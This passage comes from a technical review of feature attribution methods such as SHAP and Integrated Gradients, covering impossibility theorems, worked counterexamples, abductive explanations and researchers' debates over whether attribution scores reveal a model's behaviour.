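They then built a model for which the right answer seemed clear. Its output depends only on whether the applicant is over 50, unless the combination of age and life stage is impossible, in which case the model adds an amount that varies with life stage. The filled-in record broke the rule linking the two columns in 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions (the feature sets it evaluates), compared with 4.8% for conditional SHAP, 5.1% for ManifoldShap, which is designed to stay in the region where real data lie, and 0% for RelShap. As they increased the added amount, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age more often, while RelShap always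 ranked age first.

This is good evidence that impossible records can distort interventional scores, and that estimated distributions don't exclude all such records. It is weaker evidence that RelShap is more faithful, because the test defines the right answer using only valid inputs. Over all inputs, including impossible ones, the model does depend on life stage, and strongly when the extra amount is large. A developer checking for hidden behaviour might want to know about this dependence, which KernelSHAP detected.

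Like conditional SHAP, RelShap can credit a feature that the model ignores. If a model reads life stage and ignores age, knowing the age fixes the life stage and therefore the output, so each of the two features gets half the credit. A correlation of 0.8, however, is not a database rule, so with its default settings RelShap would treat the model $f = a$ just as interventional SHAP does, including any mixed records that are improbable but not forbidden.

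Lee and colleagues found that impossible combinations were the norm across nine datasets. On the datasets without further restrictions on permitted values, between 64% and 74% of coalitions broke at least one of the basic rules. Enforcing the rules usually changed the ranking by more than a random reference would suggest. The method added little running time and often reduced it, because feature sets that are equivalent under the rules can share a calculation. Its weak point is that it infers some of the rules from the data. In a small table, two columns may appear related by coincidence, and RelShap would then enforce a rule that does not exist. Lee and colleagues ask users to check the extracted rules, and they have not tested whether people find the resulting explanations better.

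If none of the repairs removes the need for choices, analysts can at least disclose the choices they made. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It covers the model and the exact output being explained, the definition and grouping of features, the background data, the value function, and the sampling method. It also covers which axioms hold, how large the approximation error is, how the method performed on basic sanity checks and on a measure of faithfulness or stability, and which known failures might apply. No professional body has adopted the checklist as a standard.

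Their worked example is a credit model with 14 features. The entry specifies interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records from the training data, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Readers can tell from this that some scores may rest on unlikely combinations of the two. The entry also describes the computation as exact, with "no sampling error". That is true for those 1,000 records, but Yuan and colleagues saw rankings change between backgrounds of that size, so the entry should also report how much the scores change with a different sample of 1,000 records.

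## What has been proved about inferring a model's behaviour from attributions

Even if an analyst has disclosed all of these choices and calculated the scores exactly, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Take the model $f(x) = x$, a background that averages 0, and the input $x = 0$. The output equals the average output, so the model's only feature gets a score of 0, yet raising $x$ by 1 raises the output by 1. By the linear formula, the score would also be 0 for $f(x) = 1000x$.

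Researchers sometimes take a score near zero to mean "no effect". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) that computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of cancer trials. Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. But a rule can also score zero because it raises the ratio in some combinations of rules and lowers it in others.

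Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user who knows the attribution scores at an input, but nothing else about the model, has no guarantee of inferring its behaviour near that input better than by tossing a coin. Their result applies to SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods.

### Three models with the same score

One can do a small version of their construction by hand. Suppose the input is $x = 0$, the background contains two records, −3 and 3, and everything between −1 and 1 counts as near the input.

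| Model | Behaviour near the input | Output at −3 | Output at 3 | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x, 1)$ | Rises | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(-x, 1)$ | Falls | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| $\min\bigl(0, \tfrac12(1-\lvert x\rvert)\bigr)$ | Flat | −1 | −1 | 1 |

All three models output 0 at the input and average −1 over the background. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so the single feature scores 1 in every row. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other complete method must give this score. A user who sees the prediction, the average and the score can't tell whether raising $x$ slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

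Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. The models $f(x) = x$ and $\min(x,1)$ have the same output for every $x$ up to 1, but the first scores 0 and the second scores 1 because their outputs differ at $x = 3$. For any other score $\phi$, a model that equals $x$ up to 1 and then follows a straight line to the value $3 - 2\phi$ at $x = 3$ gets that score.

The general theorem works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, for any input, feature and interval around the feature's value, there is a model with any chosen behaviour within the interval and any chosen score. Some of the background must lie outside the interval, so that the model's outputs there can change the average. The class of possible models must also include ones that combine the chosen behaviour inside the interval with a few straight pieces outside it. Moderately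 large ReLU neural networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

The proof extends the result to many features by using models that ignore all features but one. This requires a property the paper calls *linearity*: if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The ignored features then score zero, so models that behave differently can get the same full list of scores. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear. Conditional SHAP gave 40% of the credit to an unused feature, which shows that it isn't linear when features are correlated, so the many-feature theorem doesn't cover it directly. With a single feature, the two versions of SHAP are identical, so the table applies to both.

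Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that raising income would raise the output, and the alternative is that raising income would lower it. The user decides whether to reject the null by applying some rule, which may be randomised, to the scores. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for whichever model in the class makes that probability lowest.

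Now take one model of each kind with identical scores. The rule sees the same numbers for both, so it rejects the null with the same probability $p$ for both. Specificity is then at most $1-p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, which gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null with probability $p$ is right with probability exactly $1-p$ when the null is true and $p$ when it is false. The bound holds for every rule, including those that use the input and the background data, and however small the interval is. A plain gradient, by contrast, always tells a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the interval is small enough, because it depends only on the model's behaviour within that interval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have to account for the whole difference in the model's output between the input and a background that may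 be far away.

### Whether trained models resemble the counterexamples

These results may describe only worst cases. Models are trained, not picked at random from everything a neural network could represent, and training may produce models whose scores are a good guide to their behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

The counterexamples are not very exotic, though. $\min(x,1)$ is the shape one would expect in a credit model if extra income stopped mattering above some level. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that scores can mislead on average, over a family of models too simple for the main theorem to apply. One member of the family is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let the input be $x = 1$, and let the background have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The score is

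$$(a - 1) - 0.75a = \tfrac{a}{4} - 1,$$

which is positive only when $a$ is above 4. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive whenever $a$ is above 1/2. For every $a$ between 1/2 and 4, the score is therefore negative although raising $x$ slightly would raise the output. About 31% of draws fall in that range.

They generalise this to $ax^n - x$ for any power $n$ of at least 2, with backgrounds where $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1. If the background is also centred on 0, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. If the background is a single record at 0.9, close to the input, the sign is wrong for only about 1% of the quadratic models. A background close to the input makes the score measure something closer to local change. The main theorem no longer applies if the whole background lies inside the interval of interest.

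Bilodeau and colleagues tested the reply more directly with an experiment on trained networks. They used five standard tables (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points, then explained 20 test examples per network.

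To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varying a single feature by up to 10% of its spread in either direction. For the recourse task, the right answer was whether the model's output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down. For the task of finding spurious features, it was whether moving the feature changed the output by more than an 80th-percentile threshold calculated from 100 other examples. They then tried to predict these answers from the scores. A score above some threshold counted as advice to raise the feature, and an absolute score above some threshold counted as a sign that the model was sensitive to it. They repeated this with 40 thresholds.

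SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tables, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better, but failed in many cases. On the images, every method was close to chance. Widening the range to 50% of the spread or narrowing it to 1% gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, so the slope at one point is a good guide to the surrounding region.

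These results are limited evidence against the worst-case reply. The recourse rule would fail even on a linear model, where the sign of a score depends on whether the input is above or below the background average. A user who knew the model was linear could divide each score by the input's difference from the average to recover the coefficient exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because other researchers use it in practice, so the experiment is good evidence against the usual way of reading scores, but it doesn't rule out a better rule for trained networks. The theorem covers every rule, but only for the worst-case model. A better rule might therefore work on typical models, though nobody could rely on it without knowing what typical models are like.

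The image results are less informative about SHAP in particular. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and checked ten pixels per image, but changing one pixel's value barely affects most image classifiers. There were too many sets of pixels to sample well, so the SHAP software masked groups of pixels instead. When gradients also do no better than chance, the task may be part of the reason.

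### Limits on gradients, LIME and other local methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* why switching to local methods can only be a partial answer, even if those methods do better on tables. They show that eight methods, including LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear function to the model over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. Plain gradients use a vanishingly small region, while KernelSHAP uses inputs with some features switched off.

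Han and colleagues' *no free lunch* theorem applies to models that no linear function can match everywhere. However well an explanation fits such a model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the error the best linear function would make over the whole input space. It is therefore futile to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood first. For example, someone who could raise their income by \$5,000 would choose a method that looks at changes of about \$5,000.

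Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, object to describing SHAP as a local approximation. They point out that the scores depend on the input's coordinates but not on how the model behaves near the input, so the scores need not be related to the gradient. Their disagreement with Han and colleagues is mostly about the word "local". KernelSHAP does fit a linear function, as Han and colleagues say, but the inputs it fits can be as far away as the background data. The table of three models supports Bordt and von Luxburg's point about the gradient, since the score is 1 for all three models while the slopes at the input are 1, −1 and 0.

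A separate limit applies to attribution methods used for advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a user could reach a satisfactory output by changing their features within some set distance, the scores point in a direction that gets them there. It is *robust* if a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump, so that similar applicants get similar advice.

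Their example is $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1. Users below −0.25 have to move left, users above 0.25 have to move right, and those in between can go either way. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero at some point between them, where a user gets no direction from it even though moving either way would work.

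This failure occurs where the advice has to switch, whereas the construction of Bilodeau and colleagues works at any input. Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. A method could also return several directions instead of one. When a user simply wants a different classification, both properties are achievable if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, which has no dents or holes. Linear classifiers meet that condition, but adding a single squared term can break it. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related conflict for rankings of correlated features, which cannot be faithful, stable and complete all at once.)

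### What SHAP recovers exactly

There are also positive theorems. Bordt and von Luxburg extend the linear formula to *generalized additive models*, which add up a separate curve for each feature. If the model is $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, interventional SHAP gives

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \text{the background average of } g_i,$$

however strongly the features are correlated. In a credit model of this kind, the score for income is exactly how far the income curve at this applicant's income lies above or below its average. Credit scores and similar models often come close to this form, so this is a guarantee of some practical value.

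The three models in the table are additive too, since each has only one feature. Exact recovery and the impossibility theorem both hold for them because they concern different quantities. In all three cases, SHAP recovers a value of 1, which is the height of the curve at the input relative to its average. The user in the hypothesis test wants to know the slope, which a single height doesn't determine.

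Scores at several inputs can show whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature, even when the score at one input cannot. For $\min(x,1)$, the scores at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 1 and 2, and for $\min(-x,1)$ they are 2, 1 and 0, so the score at 0 doesn't distinguish the two functions. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a user who has the scores for only one input. Plots of one feature's scores for many people can be very useful because, for an additive model, the points trace out the curve. With such a model, the difference between two people's scores for a feature is the change in output when only that feature changes from one person's value to the other's, which one could also get by running the model twice.

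Most complex models are not additive, and their plots show a cloud of points instead of a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg explain the cloud by splitting any model into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to all $d$ features together. The term for a set $S$ is

$$f_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

The interaction term for a pair of features is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. SHAP divides each term equally among the features in it, so a feature's score also depends on the values of the other features.

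This decomposition distinguishes the AND and OR models that had identical SHAP charts. At the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0), AND has a term of 0 for each single feature and 1 for the pair, while OR has 1 for each single feature and −1 for the pair. SHAP splits the pair's term equally between the two features, so each feature gets $0 + \tfrac12$ under AND and $1 - \tfrac12$ under OR, which both equal $\tfrac12$.

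Bordt and von Luxburg therefore propose *n-Shapley values*, which give separate scores to groups of up to $n$ features. These scores exactly recover any model whose interactions involve no more than $n$ features at a time. But allowing larger groups requires many more scores. A model with ten features has 55 scores if groups are limited to pairs and 1,023 if they can be any size. When they applied the method to a random forest that predicts income, they found that the forest relied on interactions among large numbers of features. A short list of scores can't fully describe such a model, even if every score is exact.

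### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether scores can be used to answer particular questions, such as which way to move a feature. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything substantial about the model at all. They started from an informal conjecture that a model with useful explanations at every input must be simple.

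Suppose the recipient of an explanation knows that the model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees. From the prediction for one input, the recipient can rule out every model that predicts something different for that input. From the explanation, they can also rule out every model that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set left after seeing only the prediction.

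The *Rademacher complexity* of a set of models measures how well the set can fit noise. Each of $n$ random inputs is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the complexity is how closely the best-fitting model in the set matches these labels on average. An explanation is informative if it lowers this complexity by ruling out models that the prediction alone does not. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivially faithful, but it rules out nothing further and so isn't informative. A gradient is highly informative about a linear model, because together with the prediction it determines the whole function. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the splits. It rules out only the few trees with a split exactly at this input, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before.

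Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the class contains decision trees of every depth, even though SHAP, unlike a gradient, takes in outputs from all over the input space. A SHAP score depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the person being explained. If all the features are continuous, randomly chosen people will almost certainly share none with that person. A deep enough tree can give each of these people a tiny leaf of their own, with whatever output the coin toss assigns, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average and the SHAP chart the same. An applicant who studies the chart therefore can't rule out any pattern of decisions for any finite group of applicants who share no feature values with them.

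More surprisingly, the same is true of additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP gives the exact height of each curve at the applicant's own values, but the curve could jump anywhere else. So reading a plot of many people's scores as a smooth curve means assuming that the model doesn't jump between those people's values.

SHAP becomes informative when the depth of the trees has a fixed limit. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. By completeness, the prediction and the scores together reveal the model's average output. Günther and colleagues choose random inputs that use up all the leaves, which leaves the tree too little freedom to also produce the required average. The tree therefore cannot fit some labels that it could fit if only its predictions had to match.

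The test behind this positive result is easy to pass. The proof uses only the sum of the scores, so a lender could pass by reporting the prediction and the average output, with no scores for individual features. The proof also allows any limit on depth. A tree of depth 30 qualifies, although it could have over a billion leaves and the proof would need at least that many random inputs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they establish only whether an explanation carries information, and leave measuring how much to later work.

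The negative result also has limits. "Uninformative" scores can still be correct, and they can still rule out some models. For example, a SHAP chart rules out every tree with a different average output. The proof also requires continuous features, but lenders' tables usually contain yes/no columns, where many applicants share values. Developers also rarely use trees of unlimited depth. Many limit the depth and add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the theorems about single trees don't settle that case.

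Günther and colleagues argue that a useful explanation of a single decision should also limit what the model can do at other inputs, because SHAP and its rivals all evaluate the model there. This is their reply to the possible objection that an explanation only has to justify the decision, not reveal the rest of the model. Their argument seems right for anyone who wants to check or predict the model's behaviour. Someone who only wants to know how the output differs from a stated reference gets an exact answer from SHAP whether or not the model is simple.

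Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply extra information with an explanation. A developer could guarantee a property of the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change, or state that the explanation hardly changes within a certain distance of the input. They prove that a gradient with such a guarantee is informative for any differentiable model with a bounded slope, although a gradient alone is not. In both cases, someone has to examine the model itself to establish the extra information.

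### Querying the model directly

When a user has a particular question and can run the model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of changing the input and looking at the output. To find out whether \$5,000 more income would help a rejected applicant, one can add \$5,000 to the applicant's income and run the model again. The answer doesn't depend on background data.

Showing that a feature has *no* effect nearby is harder, because the model might respond only to values that nobody tried. Bilodeau and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. If the output moves noticeably at one value, it must then also move slightly at neighbouring values, and random queries will probably land on some of them. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and each extra query reduces the chance of missing a real one. Suppose the output can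 change by at most 1 for each unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. A dozen random queries on one feature then have a better than 90% chance of detecting it.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels on an X-ray. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would give over 90% sensitivity with no false alarms. In their own experiments on tabular data, SHAP took around 50,000 runs for each explanation, because they evaluated 500 sets of features against 100 background records.

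Testing each of the ten pixels separately would need only about 120 runs, but it could miss joint effects like the one in the OR model. The guarantee also depends on the limit on steepness, which users of a large network seldom know. Without that limit, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike.

Direct queries also require a user to know what to ask. A developer who has never thought of watermarks won't test those ten pixels, while an attribution assigns a score to every part of the image. These theorems don't rule out using the scores to pick suspicious features and then changing those features to see how the model responds. A feature the model uses could still score zero and escape attention, as $x$ could in the model $f(x) = x$.

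## Exact Shapley scores on small classifiers that can be checked by hand

If a model has only a few yes/no features, one can run it on every possible input to see what it does and compute its exact Shapley scores. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used such models in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* to argue that SHAP can rank features wrongly even without approximation error. Their later work includes models in which one feature determines the prediction but scores zero, while features that don't affect that prediction get nonzero scores.

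### A decisive feature that scores zero

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a family of models with two features, each either 0 or 1. In one of these models, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 4 if the second feature is 0, and 0 if it is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the task is to explain the output of 1 at (1,1).

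| Known features | Possible outputs | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| First | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the first feature joins first, it lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. If it joins second, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of +0.5. The two cancel:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-1.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-1.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.5.$$

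The scores add up to −0.5, this output minus the average, so efficiency holds. But the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, so changing the second feature at (1,1) does nothing, while changing the first lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The other members of the family output $1-6\alpha$ at (0,0) and $1+2\alpha$ at (0,1), where $\alpha$ is any number except 0. The first feature always scores 0 and the second always scores $\alpha$, so the gap between them can be as large as one likes. (The example above has $\alpha = -\tfrac12$.)

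Comparing the input with one background record at a time, as Merrick and Taly did for the bicycle rentals, shows the cancellation. The first feature scores −1 against (0,0), +1 against (0,1) and 0 against the other two records.

### Feature values that guarantee a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva judge SHAP by a standard from logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and *irrelevant* otherwise. At (1,1), the only abductive explanation is the first feature alone, so the second feature is irrelevant.

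This standard distinguishes the AND and OR models that had identical SHAP charts. At (1,1), AND has one abductive explanation containing both features, because neither is enough alone. OR has two, each containing one feature. The explanations differ even though both features are relevant in each model.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) proves that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that one could alter to get a different prediction. Someone trying to flip the prediction with as few changes as possible therefore never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

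"Irrelevant" describes a feature at one input, not in the whole model. At (0,1), the output of 0 depends on both features, so the second feature is relevant there. In terms of the four meanings of "the model uses this feature", the model depends on the second feature somewhere, but nudging that feature at (1,1) has no effect.

### The honours student

The same two researchers later published a pair of decision trees, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reuses one of them. The trees predict how many extra-curricular activities each student at an imaginary college will take up. The first tree predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for humanities and science students.

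The student has honours status, comes from an urban household and studies science. Honours status alone guarantees a prediction of 1, but its Shapley score is 0. Household scores 0.083 and field of study scores −0.5, although neither could change the prediction for an honours student.

The second tree differs only in its predictions for arts students without honours, yet there honours status gets the highest score. The formula shows why. If the tree predicts $s$ activities for the non-urban arts students and $t$ for the urban ones, the scores are

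$$\phi_{\text{honours}} = \tfrac12 - \frac{s+2t}{36}, \qquad \phi_{\text{field}} = -\frac{s+2t}{36}.$$

With 4 and 7, the fraction is exactly 1/2. If both predictions were 2 instead, honours status would score 0.33 and field of study −0.17. The tree's predictions for honours students would stay the same, but SHAP would compare this student's prediction with a lower average prediction.

### How often irrelevant features come out ahead

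A decisive feature scores exactly zero only by coincidence. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* works out the general case for two features. If the output is $a$ when the first feature is 1, $b$ at (0,1) and $c$ at (0,0), the first feature scores $\tfrac{a}{2} - \tfrac{3b}{8} - \tfrac{c}{8}$ at (1,1). This is zero only if $a = (3b+c)/4$. Raising the 4 in the first example to 5 changes the score from 0 to −0.125. The wrong ranking is less fragile, because the second feature then scores −0.625, which is still much larger in absolute value.

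Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that turn four yes/no features into a yes/no answer. In 61.7% of them, Shapley scores rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. That figure overstates the risk for a single prediction, because each function has 16 inputs at which this could happen. Their counts imply that the wrong order occurs at about 10% of all inputs, and that a relevant feature scores zero at no more than about 4% of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong order can occur in functions with any number of yes/no features.

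Most of those functions don't resemble anything a developer would train, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the tree, and on 995 of 3,200 inputs (31%) across all six trees. In one tree, at least two of the three highest-ranked features were irrelevant on 25.8% of inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the trees.

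This is reasonable evidence that Shapley scores can rank features in the wrong order, by the logical standard, even for functions that weren't built to make them do so. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in credit or medical models. The trees are small, and the experiment weighted every combination of feature values equally rather than by how often it occurs. At least two of the datasets are logic problems, a multiplexer and a parity function, in which features matter mainly in combination.

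The SHAP software adds errors of its own. On the same trees, it put the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs. That measure is strict, because one swapped pair counts as a failure, but about 70% of inputs had more than four pairs in the wrong order.

### Two questions with different answers

SHAP's defenders can reply that these scores contain no mistake. An abductive explanation identifies feature values that guarantee the prediction, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average output among the features. In the two-feature model, the average output is 2.5 when the second feature is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1. The second feature is therefore a sensible part of any account of why an output of 1 is below the overall average of 1.5.

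One of Huang and Marques-Silva's own examples supports this defence. A function of four yes/no features outputs 1 everywhere except at (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,0,1). At the input (0,0,0,1), changing any one of the last three features lowers the output from 1 to 0. Fixing those three features guarantees an output of 1, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet the first feature's score, −0.172, is the largest in absolute terms. The other three each score 0.120.

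The negative score reflects how the classifier behaves, although Huang and Marques-Silva present it as a failure. When the first feature is 1, the output is 1 for all eight combinations of the other features. When it is 0, the output is 1 for only five of the eight, so a value of 0 counts against an output of 1. The abductive explanation does not show that switching the first feature to 1 would keep the output at 1 however the other three changed.

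Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, call scores "misleading" when an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero. By that definition, the examples show that exact Shapley scores can be misleading. But the definition assumes that the user wants to know which feature values guarantee the prediction, and scores that satisfy efficiency and the other Shapley axioms need not show that.

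The critics make a stronger case against the way people read the scores. They cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), who applied Shapley values to model predictions before SHAP existed, for the interpretation that a score of 0 means no contribution. Even with exact scores, an honours student who saw a 0 next to "honours" would surely read it that way and wrongly conclude that the only fact that mattered to her prediction had contributed nothing.

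Relevance also depends on how large a change in a numeric output counts as a different prediction, which someone has to choose. Létoffé and colleagues use a regression tree that outputs 1 if the first feature is 1, −0.5 at (0,0) and 1.5 at (0,1). At (1,1) the SHAP scores are 0 and 0.25. If every change counts, only the first feature is relevant. If only changes larger than 0.6 count, both features are relevant, because fixing the second feature at 1 limits the output to 1 or 1.5 and so is also enough to guarantee the prediction. An abductive explanation also has to hold for every combination of values, so a record that could never occur can prevent a set of features from counting as an explanation.

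### A value function based on guarantees

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function. The new $v(S)$ is 1 if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, the four values become 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

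Renaming the classes can't change the new scores either. This is an advantage when the outputs are categories, because ordinary SHAP treats class numbers as quantities. Suppose the 4 in the first example were only a category label, and a developer changed it to 2. The first feature's ordinary SHAP score would rise from 0 to 0.25, although the classifier would still sort every input into the same category.

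But the new scores omit much of the information that SHAP gives. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether income raised or lowered a predicted risk, or by how much. They also can't distinguish AND from OR at (1,1), where each feature scores 1/2 in both models, because reducing a list of abductive explanations to one number per feature discards the difference again.

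Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that needs less computation. They replaced the model's output with 1 when the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise, then ran the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But the change can't fix the scores of yes/no classifiers. In the four-feature example, the output would not change, so the irrelevant feature would keep its score of −0.172.

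### The cost of a guarantee

Proving that a set of feature values guarantees a prediction requires ruling out every exception. For a model with four yes/no features, that means checking a table of 16 rows, but with 30 features the table has over a billion. Fast methods can find one abductive explanation for some kinds of model, including decision trees and a class of logic circuits called d-DNNFs. For other kinds, even finding one is hard. The corrected scores can be hard to calculate even when finding one explanation is easy. For d-DNNFs, an algorithm can calculate ordinary SHAP scores exactly in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating the corrected scores is NP-hard.

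Their software, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the corrected scores by sampling sets of features. For complex models, nuSHAP also weakens the guarantee by checking only a recorded sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every input in the sample with the same values for those features gets the same prediction, so nuSHAP misses any exception outside the sample. Létoffé and colleagues allow the training data to be used as the sample, which can fail in the same way as the most direct estimate of conditional SHAP. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, every feature again gets an equal score, whatever the model does.

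Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tables and a collection of handwritten digits, using a measure of ranking agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small table of iris flowers, about 0.7 on the multiplexer problem, between 0.3 and 0.4 on a table of adults' incomes, and 0 on the digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which fits the result for the digits but not the one for the irises. Low agreement also doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, since the two tools measure different things.

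### The call to reassess published findings

The early examples use a handful of yes/no features and arbitrary class numbers, unlike most models in use. In a 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues give examples of regression models with continuous inputs that have the same problem. In one family, a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output, yet the first feature again fixes the prediction and scores zero. They also prove that such cases exist among models that can be differentiated any number of times. The problem therefore doesn't depend on jumps in the output or on class labels, though these results don't show how often training produces such a model.

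In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. They quote a defence by He and Shaposhnik (2025), who acknowledge that some studies have found limitations but point to SHAP's record in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues correctly reply that popularity can't establish rigour, but their own evidence comes from constructed models and comparisons of rankings. They don't redo a published analysis to see whether its findings change.

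This criticism matters most for studies that dismissed a variable because its SHAP scores were close to zero. Even exact scores don't support that conclusion, and researchers can check it by changing the variable and running the model again. Exact scores do support claims about which features pushed predictions above the average, as long as the study states its background data.

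## Tests on models built to rely on known features

Huang and Marques-Silva could check their small classifiers on every possible input, but nobody can do that for an image classifier with thousands of pixels. To know which features a larger model uses, researchers therefore have to make one that depends on a known feature. They then run an attribution method on it and measure how much of the credit goes to that feature. The feature might be a term in a formula, a colour that a network counts, or a watermark planted in the training images.

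The main difficulty in these tests is making sure that the model depends on the planted feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that expected both sets of objects to receive credit would have marked down an attribution that correctly gave none to the central ones.

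### Models written as formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoided this problem by writing the models themselves. They generated 2,000 random formulas, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, which ignores two of its four features. They could calculate each term's value for any input and compare it with the attribution scores. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so they added the average back. If a term involved two features, they compared it with the sum of those features' scores, so SHAP's equal split of joint effects did not count as an error.

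Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods on models built from known formulas, and SHAP came closest to the correct scores. But every method did worse as the formulas gained more features and more complex interactions. They blame assumptions such as the independence of features, but that doesn't seem to explain SHAP's errors. In exact interventional SHAP, the scores of features that share a term add up to that term's value minus its average, however complicated the term is. The errors therefore probably come from KernelSHAP's sampling.

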